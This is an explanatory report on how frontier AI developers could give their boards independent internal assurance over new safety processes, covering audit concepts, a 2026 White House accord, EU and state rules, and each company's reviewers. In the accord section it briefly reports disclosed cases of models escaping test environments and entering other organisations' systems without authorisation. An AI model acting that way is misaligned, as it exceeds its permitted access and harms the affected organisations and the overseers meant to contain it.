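# Internal assurance of new safety processes at AI developers

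## What internal assurance is, and why new safety processes are hard to assure

Internal assurance means checking, from inside an organisation, whether its procedures for managing risk achieve their purpose, and reporting the findings to the board. In banks, listed companies and government bodies, a standing team called internal audit does most of this work. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, took it up later. Several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A framework leaves much to everyday procedures for running the tests, reading the results, deciding who may use the model and recording the reasons. Directors want to know whether those procedures work, and if a model is due for release,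 they may need an answer within weeks of a procedure's introduction.

In this invented example, a frontier AI developer requires a documented risk review before its staff may run a new model version as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself using a computer's files and tools). The requirement takes effect on 1 March, and the developer revises it on 12 April. A public release of the model is due on 31 May. By then the review will have run 30 times, 20 before the revision and 10 after it.

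The review is a safety process, a repeatable procedure meant to reduce risk from a model. A process consists of controls, the individual steps or mechanisms that prevent or detect failures. In the example, one control might be a form on which the team describes what the agent will be able to access. Another might be a software lock that keeps the agent from starting until someone outside the team has approved the form.

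Assurance is a conclusion about whether a process does its job, backed by evidence and given by someone who is not responsible for the process. If the head of research tells the board that the reviews are going well, the board has a report from management, which may be accurate, but it does not have assurance. The definition in *Glossary Comparison* (2024), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, also requires a comparison with "established criteria", meaning specifications of the state the activity should be in. A finding is a gap between those criteria and what the auditor saw. Internal auditors also give advice, for instance on how to write a new policy, but advice does not include a conclusion about whether a process does its job.

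Internal audit is a function inside an organisation, headed by the chief audit executive, that examines the organisation's risk management, controls and governance and reports to the board. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI researchers often use the term more loosely, for any audit a company carries out on itself.

### Who does what

According to Schuett, most listed companies divide the work using the three lines model. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the risk software vendor Protecht, traces the model to practice that Britain's financial regulator had already noticed in 2003. The IIA adopted it in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and dropped "of defence" from the name in 2020.

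In *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020), the first line does the organisation's work and is responsible for the risks that come with it. In the invented example, the first line is the research team that wants to run the new version as an agent. It would fill in the review and keep the agent within any limits the review sets. The second line supports and challenges the first. Here, a risk or safety team would write the review's questions, read the completed forms and send back the weak ones. Internal audit, the third line, would check whether the whole arrangement catches the risks it is meant to catch and report the result to the board.

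Under the IIA's text, people whose monitoring and advice feed into management's decisions are part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines. A safety team therefore does not count as third line, even though its members are the ones who say no. A head of safety with direct access to the directors can tell them a lot, but the safety team's opinion of its own review is still not independent assurance.

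Auditors can lose their independence in the same way. The IIA expects them to decline assurance work on anything they run or recently ran, and to leave it to a qualified third party. The risk that reviewers will judge leniently what they helped to design is called the self-review threat. One safeguard is a cooling-off period, the time that must pass before someone may audit work they were responsible for. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards, stresses that auditors can be independent of management without being isolated from it.

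In July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 text with a new statement. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure and has more on accountability and coordination. Protecht's commentary agrees, but criticises a companion statement that lets internal auditors do work that second-line risk teams commonly do. The IIA answers on its *Statements of Position* page that a chief audit executive who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards. The criticism has some force at an AI developer, where few people understand the models well. An auditor who does will probably be asked to help build processes that later need auditing.

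### How internal audit differs from the checks developers already have

Much of the existing scrutiny concerns models. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and outside organisations run some of the best-known evaluations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists METR, which tests for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which assesses skill at cyberattacks. In the invented example, an evaluation could establish that the new version is good at breaking into computer systems, but not whether anyone read that result before starting the agent.

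The people who carry out a safety team's own checks are close to the process and usually know the subject better than any auditor, but they are checking their own work or that of colleagues they see every day. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also run the evaluations during its training, and that they have reason to play down a worrying result, consciously or not. An internal auditor would ask how the team chose its tests and whether anyone challenged its interpretation of the results.

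External auditors can ask the same questions more independently because they do not work for the company. A familiar example is an accounting firm that checks a company's accounts against a recognised accounting standard. But outsiders know less about how the company runs, and a developer may be unwilling to show them its most sensitive material. Developers also hold external security certificates, but as of December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that any kind of assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. External schemes largely did not cover the internal use of models before release, which the review in the example governs.

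### Schuett's case for an audit function

Discussion of internal audit at these companies largely began with Schuett's paper, which first appeared in 2023 and was later accepted by the journal *Risk Analysis*. The paper starts with a problem that boards generally face. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief audit executive reports to the board on how far it can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

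Schuett argues that the problem is worse where methods of assessing risk are new. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, there is little history for estimating likelihoods, and some of the methods in use will turn out to be flawed. Schuett found no sign in public information that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit function to look for those flaws.

The first benefit listed in the paper is that auditors could find practices that do not work. They could examine how a developer decides which capabilities to test, hire outsiders to try to breach its security, or sit in on meetings to see whether staff follow the safety framework in substance. At the time, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included commitments to pause development or deployment if safeguards fell short. Because a pause would cost so much, the people applying the framework had a strong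 incentive to decide that the safeguards were good enough.

The second benefit Schuett describes is a better-informed board. The paper's cautionary example is OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and then had to resign. Schuett does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome. The last benefit is a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens dismissal for speaking up, could go to internal audit. Because internal audit is separate from management but inside the company, sensitive details need not leave the company. Schuett concedes that handling such reports is not a typical job for auditors.

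Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. It adds friction and may delay a release by weeks or months, though Schuett thinks such a delay could benefit the developer as well as the public. Senior managers can capture the auditors. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both AI and auditing. A developer can teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett recommends a mix. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which an internal audit team stays in charge and brings in outside specialists for parts of the work.

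The case for internal audit at AI developers rests mostly on analogy. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are the ones that pay for good auditors, and there was no audit function at an AI developer to study. The argument that boards need an independent source of information is more persuasive and does not depend on those studies. Schuett did not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and wanted regulation eventually so that developers would not "grade their own homework".

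### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor can assess both the design adequacy and the operating effectiveness of a process. Design adequacy is whether the process would achieve its aim if people followed it as written. Operating effectiveness is whether people did follow it, and whether it worked, over a stated period. American auditors of financial reporting test both, according to *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* from the PCAOB, the body that oversees auditors of US public companies.

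Suppose the form in the example has no question about which passwords and files the agent can reach. Staff could complete it without error thirty times and still start an agent that can open the payroll records, because the design is inadequate. Now suppose the form does have that question, but two teams start their agents before anyone has approved the answers. In that case the process has failed in operation, though its design may be fine.

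An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge a process's design but can easily miss the second kind of failure. Gomez and colleagues recall that Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach. It also had known software weaknesses that nobody had patched, and attackers used them. To judge how a process operates, an auditor needs interviews, incident records and other evidence of what people actually did, and that evidence takes time to accumulate.

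Auditors also differ in how much confidence they claim. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence and needs extensive evidence. Limited assurance is a lower level, used when the auditor gathered less evidence or less was available. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for external practitioners, distinguishes the two in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) by the risk of a wrong conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states an opinion outright. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error, but the work must still make a clearly noticeable difference to the reader's confidence.

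In the example, an auditor might want to say whether staff obtained approval before starting each agent. The auditor could give reasonable assurance that they did after examining every approval record, checking the system logs for when each agent started, and using interviews to explain any oddities. If the auditor only read a handful of forms, checked a few start times and talked to the safety team, they could give limited assurance, stating that they had found nothing to suggest that staff started agents without approval.

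These terms can mislead a board. In the Chartered IIA's *Assurance definitions*, guidance for British internal auditors, "limited assurance" is a grade for the controls themselves. It means they are not operating effectively and several important ones are absent or ignored. IIA-Australia's *Assurance Types* (2025) says that internal auditing does not use the terms, although the IIA's global glossary allows both. A director used to the British grades could read "limited assurance" as a failing grade when the auditor meant that the evidence was thin. Gomez and colleagues, writing about AI developers, use the terms to describe the evidence, and an auditor who does the same should say so.

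### Why a new process is hard to assure

Expense claims are easier to audit than a new safety process. The rules have been the same for years, everyone agrees what a proper claim looks like, and the auditor can check last year's claims against those rules. An auditor examining a risk review that began on 1 March has very little of this to work with.

First, there may be no agreed criteria for auditing a new safety process. Schuett observed that audit methods for frontier AI did not yet exist, that they were hard to write because the field had not settled on good practice, and that they might soon go out of date. An auditor can instead use the developer's own policy as the criteria. This is useful for checking whether staff followed the policy, but a weak review process would pass if everyone followed it. To judge the design of the process, the auditor needs a standard from outside it.

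The review has run 30 times in thirteen weeks, but only 10 of those runs used the version on which the release will rely. The first 20, all from the six weeks before 12 April, used a version that is no longer in force. Whether they still count depends on what changed. If the developer only reworded a few questions, much of the old evidence probably carries over, but if it moved the power of approval to a different group of people, the earlier approvals provide little evidence about the new approvers. The serious harms that such a review should prevent are also hopefully rare, so thirty uneventful runs could look much the same whether or not the review works, and more runs would solve this problem only slowly.

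The process is also likely to keep changing. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and Schuett warns that good methods of assurance are hard to develop when safety practices and company structures keep changing. Each revision leaves auditors with few relevant runs to assess. A developer could freeze the review to give auditors something stable to measure, but that would also preserve any flaws staff had found in it.

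These problems matter more because the board cannot wait. An auditor who waits for a longer record will report after 31 May, when the model is already public. Reporting in time means relying on at most ten runs of the current version, or fewer if the board wants the report a week or two before the decision. Under the IAASB's rules, an external practitioner who cannot give even limited assurance must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw if a qualified conclusion would not serve the reader either. That is honest, but it leaves the directors with only management's word. Meanwhile, the developer's staff have relied on the review every time they have let an agent start since 1 March.

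## What AI developers have agreed to, and who checks their safety processes now

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how the companies will control and audit their own AI models. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

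The accord is the companies' most direct joint promise about who will check their safety processes. Rules on the same subject in the European Union, California and New York have more legal force.

### The accord's four layers

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits, starting with internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. This monitoring covers training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.

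The second layer is an internal team with the authority to ensure that the controls work as intended and that problems are fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that hears from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the line about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the environments meant to contain them.

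Most of the arrangement fits the three lines model easily. The research and product teams that run the controls are the first line, and a safety team that monitors them is the second. The board committee is part of the governing body, to which all three lines answer. The external auditor is outside the organisation.

The internal team's role is less clear. The drafters may have had an audit function in mind, since checking whether controls work is a job for internal audit and the board committee is supposed to hear from internal auditors. But the team must also ensure that problems get fixed, and an auditor who took charge of repairs would face a self-review threat. The accord describes the external auditor and the board committee as independent, but not the internal team.

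A later White House statement describes something even less like internal audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to form an internal team by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. Monitoring models is second-line work, and on that wording a company could probably comply by pointing to its existing safety team.

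Another gap is that the accord does not require reviewers to conclude whether the controls are adequately designed. The internal team and the external auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", which tests operating effectiveness against the company's own intentions. In the invented example, a review form that left out the agent's access to passwords would pass as long as staff always completed it, although a careful auditor would raise the problem anyway.

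The companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. Until those standards are written, auditors have no common criteria to apply. The accord presents the four layers as a reason for customers and the public to trust the technology, but it contains no commitment to publish what the auditors find. It has no penalties, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort.

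The accord also sets no qualifications for the external auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for such rules, partly to protect audit firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. The writer has a commercial interest in such rules. Still, when auditors have no minimum standard to meet, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer an undemanding one.

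### Is self-policing enough?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made the same underlying argument about an earlier Trump administration policy in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he wrote that "Power does not regulate itself." Brookings takes donations from Google and Meta, two of the companies Wheeler wants regulated.

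The text supports Wheeler's view, because it lets a company choose who sits on its internal team, which auditor to hire and what its controls are supposed to achieve. These choices largely determine what an audit can find. The accord's origins also raise doubts about it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg then drafted the accord.

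Other critics doubt self-regulation in general. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, calls the technology industry's record of self-regulation "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

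The administration argues that government does better by working with AI companies than by regulating them, a preference the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods. This argument is reasonable where nobody yet knows how to audit a safety process well, because a law written now could lock in poor methods.

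Some supporters see the accord as a first step. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other governance questions open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

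The board committee may be the most useful part for internal assurance, because auditors who report to it directly can bypass executives who would prefer a milder report. But the committee will learn little if those auditors are a safety team reviewing its own work, and external reviewers may not make up for that. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will lead to meaningful oversight.

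### The European code is closer to internal audit

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is also voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to areas such as public safety. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it remains subject to the Act.

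Commitment 8 of that chapter deals with who is responsible for what. It separates four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company handles systemic risk;
- owning the risk, which includes managing it from day to day and responding to serious incidents;
- supporting and monitoring the people who own it;
- giving assurance to the board, or to another suitable independent body, that the company's processes are adequate.

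This is nearly the three lines model with a board above it. The Code also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient. A board committee or similar body is responsible for oversight, and executives in charge of research or products own the risk. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a chief audit executive is responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and by outsiders where appropriate.

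In the invented example, the chief audit executive would have to tell the board whether the risk review was adequate, which is a broader question than whether it was operating as intended.

The chapter also requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think something has gone wrong. They must consider whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. These questions correspond closely to design adequacy and operating effectiveness, but signatories do not have to give the work to an independent team.

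A company can also meet commitment 8 without an audit department. The Code says internal assurance providers may have responsibilities "if available", and the arrangement with a chief audit executive is only one way to comply. Each signatory must send the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how it divides the responsibilities. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders cannot easily tell who provides assurance at each company, or whether anyone does.

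### California and New York require disclosure, not audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, and how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, the risks that the review in the example is meant to catch. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of those internal risks to California's Office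 of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

The statute sets few standards for the quality of any of this. A committee of executives could count as internal governance, and no developer has to hire an auditor. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

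SB 53 does make a developer's own promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. If the developer in the example had promised that internal audit would test its risk reviews every quarter, missing a quarter could be unlawful, so a cautious lawyer might advise against promising it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Schuett wanted internal audit to provide such a channel. Under the law, a board can receive these warnings even if the company has no internal auditors, but someone still has to investigate them.

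*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then have powers to verify the companies' claims. The report treats verification as unfinished and recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

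Singer and colleagues say the state still has to choose, among other things, how detailed the published frameworks should be. The level of detail also matters to internal auditors. They can test almost nothing in a framework that commits the company to "appropriate review", but if it states who must approve an agent, and before what event, they can check it against a log. Several contributors to the report have since changed jobs. One writer went to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services and an adviser to OpenAI, so although they know the subject well, they are not all disinterested.

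New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. A Substack article, *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, reports that the legislature originally passed mandatory safety duties with penalties of up to $30 million. Hochul replaced most of that with language close to California's. The final version caps penalties at $3 million and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

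New York's law largely follows California's on internal governance and outside review. A developer must describe its arrangements but does not have to commission an audit. Unlike California's law, New York's creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. This may matter because the department regulates banks and insurers and is used to asking how companies check themselves. It is not yet known whether the new office will ask AI developers similar questions. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to SB 53.

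### Who reviews safety processes at each company

Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised to. Their safety frameworks describe internal reviewers, most of whom help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Fewer check afterwards whether staff followed the rules. The documents discussed here predate the accord, and the companies may have reorganised since.

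At **Anthropic**, the central figure is the Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The officer also dealt with reports that staff had broken the policy. In 2024, Anthropic gave this management role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who also helps to lead its research.

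In the same version, Anthropic committed to something closer to an audit, a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. It also committed to more frequent internal reviews of the same kind, but the policy did not specify who would do them. These reviews would not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were sound. Version 3 of the policy replaced this one in February 2026 and relies more on published risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

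**OpenAI** has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company. According to the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead with a release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The group also oversees the design of the framework and compliance with it, which creates a self-review threat because its members helped to shape the rules and apply them.

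The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, sits above it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. The committee is well placed to receive audit reports, but it is not an audit function itself. The Preparedness Framework does not provide for internal auditors to test the Safety Advisory Group's work, so the committee has to rely largely on management for information or look outside the company.

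**Google DeepMind** spreads the work across several councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three that might approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, was also to review periodically how the company was implementing the framework. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) This review is close to a compliance test, but the council also recommended safety measures, and its leader was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. The framework did not say that the council reported to the board of DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, whose directors would need the assurance.

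**Meta** disclosed less. Under its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a group of senior decision-makers from several disciplines reviews the evidence on a model's risks and decides whether the model can be developed further or released. The framework does not name the group's members or the people they answer to, and it includes no separate check on whether staff followed the process.

At **SpaceX**, the relevant document is the Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025. xAI planned to assign each major risk to an owner, which is first-line work. It also said it would regularly review its own adherence to the framework and let employees report breaches anonymously. The framework does not name a team to do the reviews or a board committee to receive them.

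| Company | Internal reviewer | Reports to | Tests compliance or advises on releases? | Internal audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive, then informs the board and trust | Decides on safeguards and handles reports of breaches | No |
| Anthropic | Internal procedural reviews (2025 policy) | Not disclosed | Tests compliance with procedures | Unclear, because the reviewers are not named |
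| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Advises on releases and oversees adherence | No |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Part of the foundation's board | Oversees safety decisions and can halt a release | No, but could receive an auditor's reports |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Not disclosed in the framework | Helps to approve responses to risk and reviews implementation | No |
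| Meta | Group of senior decision-makers | Not disclosed | Decides on development and release | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Risk owners, and reviews of adherence | Not disclosed | Owners manage risks; the reviews would test compliance | No sign of it |

Like most large listed companies, Alphabet and Meta have internal audit departments that report to board committees. Neither company's safety framework gives these auditors a role in checking it. Extending their work to safety processes might be quicker than setting up a new team, if the auditors could get technical help.

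A developer could satisfy the accord even more quickly by naming an existing safety body as its internal team. If OpenAI chose its Safety Advisory Group, for example, the board committee would receive a report on the controls from people who had helped design them.

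## How internal audit works in government, banks and listed companies

Governments, banks and stock exchanges have long placed auditors inside organisations and protected them from the managers they check. Their arrangements vary a lot, and some auditors with strong formal protection have still missed serious problems or lost their jobs.

In the US government, an inspector general's office inside a federal agency audits the agency's work and investigates fraud. Congress set up the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978. According to Law & Crime, it was trying to restore public trust after President Nixon's resignation. Britain's Government Internal Audit Agency, part of the Treasury, supplies auditors to most central government departments. The European Commission has an Internal Audit Service that audits its other departments.

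Bank supervisors from many countries agree on common guidance through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The current version is *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), which draws on *The internal audit function in banks* (2012). The guidance is not binding, so national supervisors decide how to apply it. In Britain, the Chartered IIA also publishes a voluntary Internal Audit Code of Practice, which has covered every sector since January 2025. For listed companies, the clearest rule comes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which requires the companies it lists to have an internal audit function.

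| | US inspectors general | UK Government Internal Audit Agency | European Commission | Banks | NYSE companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The president, with Senate approval for appointments at larger agencies | The Treasury | The Commission | The board's audit committee, under the British code | Rule does not specify |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress, which sees the inspector general's own request | Departments pay fees for audits | The Commission, which must provide adequate resources | The audit committee | Rule does not specify |
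| What access do auditors have? | All agency records, and subpoenas for outside documents | Departments' records, staff and premises | All information the work requires | All records, data and minutes | Rule does not specify |
| Who reads the reports? | The agency head and Congress | The department's top official and audit committee | The audited department and a committee of commissioners and outsiders | Management, the board and, on request, the supervisor | Management and the audit committee |
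| Are reports public? | Usually | Rarely, though departments summarise the yearly opinion | Only after the auditor confirms that fixes are in place | No | No |
| What if management refuses advice? | The inspector general tells Congress | The auditor can go to the audit committee | The auditor can go to the committee, which can alert the commissioners | The auditor tells the board, and the supervisor can step in | Rule does not specify |

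### Hiring and dismissing the head of audit

Under the British code, the board's audit committee appoints and removes the head of internal audit, so one executive who dislikes a finding cannot replace them. The Basel Committee recommends that when a bank's head of internal audit leaves, the bank promptly tell its supervisor and explain why, and that the supervisor consider meeting the person who left. In Britain, regulators must also approve whoever takes the job at a large bank.

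EU law forbids anyone from giving the European Commission's internal auditor instructions about how to do the job, and the auditor can take a dispute over this to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Congress protects inspectors general by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice before removing one. In his first term, President Trump removed several with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the president to give detailed reasons specific to each case.

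### The inspectors general removed in January 2025

That protection failed its first big test on 24 January 2025, when Trump, in the first week of his second term, dismissed inspectors general across the government. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reports that he dismissed 17. According to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the resulting lawsuit, the White House sent the inspectors general a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

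Trump had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons. CBS News reports that the top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for both and had received no answer eight months later.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. Justice Department lawyers replied that the law lets the president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the requirement to notify Congress is in a separate sentence (TribLive). The White House had already defended the dismissals by calling the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025).

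In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the eight. The president could have reinstated them, notified Congress and removed them again 30 days later, and Reyes did not consider losing those 30 days the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an injunction. TribLive reports that she was also unsure whether Congress may restrict such dismissals at all. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission.

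The Supreme Court has since held that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates". *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) explains that this leaves doubt about which less senior officials Congress can still protect from removal. The first district court to consider the question upheld such protections. In the inspectors general's case, Reyes told both sides in July 2026 to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and to arrange a conference for late August. Eighteen months after the dismissals, the court had not awarded the eight anything. Trump had meanwhile nominated replacements at several agencies, including a former Republican congressman at the Labor Department.

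The dismissals broke the law but still took effect. If an AI developer only promised to notify its board before dismissing the chief audit executive, it could likewise break that promise and the dismissal would still take effect. A rule that no dismissal is valid until the audit committee has voted for it would be harder to get around.

### Money and access

Executives who cannot dismiss an auditor may still be able to underfund one. The Basel Committee therefore wants a bank's audit committee to approve the internal audit budget, which should be flexible enough to grow if the bank's risks change. Auditors' pay should not depend on the business lines or second-line teams they audit. In the US, the president's budget must show Congress how much each inspector general asked for, so legislators can see the difference if an agency argues for less.

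Britain's Government Internal Audit Agency charges the departments it audits. This makes departments think about what they want from an audit, but an auditor may hesitate to upset a department that decides how much work to buy. An AI developer would create a similar problem if it paid for audits of its safety team out of the safety team's budget.

The Basel Committee wants auditors to be able to speak to any member of staff and to have "full and unconditional access" to records, including the minutes of all decision-making bodies. In the invented example, an auditor with these rights could read the minutes of the meeting at which approvers discussed whether to let an agent start, while the completed form might show only that they approved it. The British code also gives the chief audit executive the right to attend executive committee meetings, where the auditor can hear about plans before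 anyone writes a policy.

### When management refuses

None of these auditors can force management to follow their advice, but they can take the matter to someone with more power. An inspector general reports to Congress twice a year on recommendations that the agency has not carried out. If a problem is especially serious, the inspector general tells the agency head immediately, and the agency head must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general also publish most of their reports, leaving out classified material.

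Britain's government auditors make less of their work public. The public usually sees only a summary of the auditor's yearly opinion, in the department's annual report. The top official in a department can accept a risk against the auditor's advice, and the auditor can raise it with the department's audit committee. The European Commission must send the European Parliament a yearly summary of its auditor's recommendations and what departments did about them, so legislators can at least ask about those still outstanding.

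In a bank, the head of audit tells the board which findings senior managers have not fixed. The Basel Committee also asks auditors to step in when risk managers and senior executives disagree sharply about how much risk the bank faces. If the risk managers have not told the board, the head of audit should. A similar rule would be useful at an AI developer. If the safety team wanted another month of tests and the head of research did not, the directors would learn of the dispute even if the head of safety decided not to pursue it.

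A bank's supervisor meets the internal auditors regularly and can ask for their reports. A supervisor who finds internal audit weak should demand a written plan to improve it, and may judge the whole bank to be riskier. The Basel Committee warns directors not to assume that their auditors are doing well just because the supervisor has found nothing wrong.

### The stock exchange rule asks for much less

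The NYSE requires listed companies to have an internal audit function but sets few other requirements for it. Its purpose is to give management and the audit committee continuing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls (Dunshee, 2026, *IPOs*). A company can outsource all of the work to any firm except the one that audits its accounts. The audit committee must oversee internal audit's performance and periodically meet the internal auditors separately.

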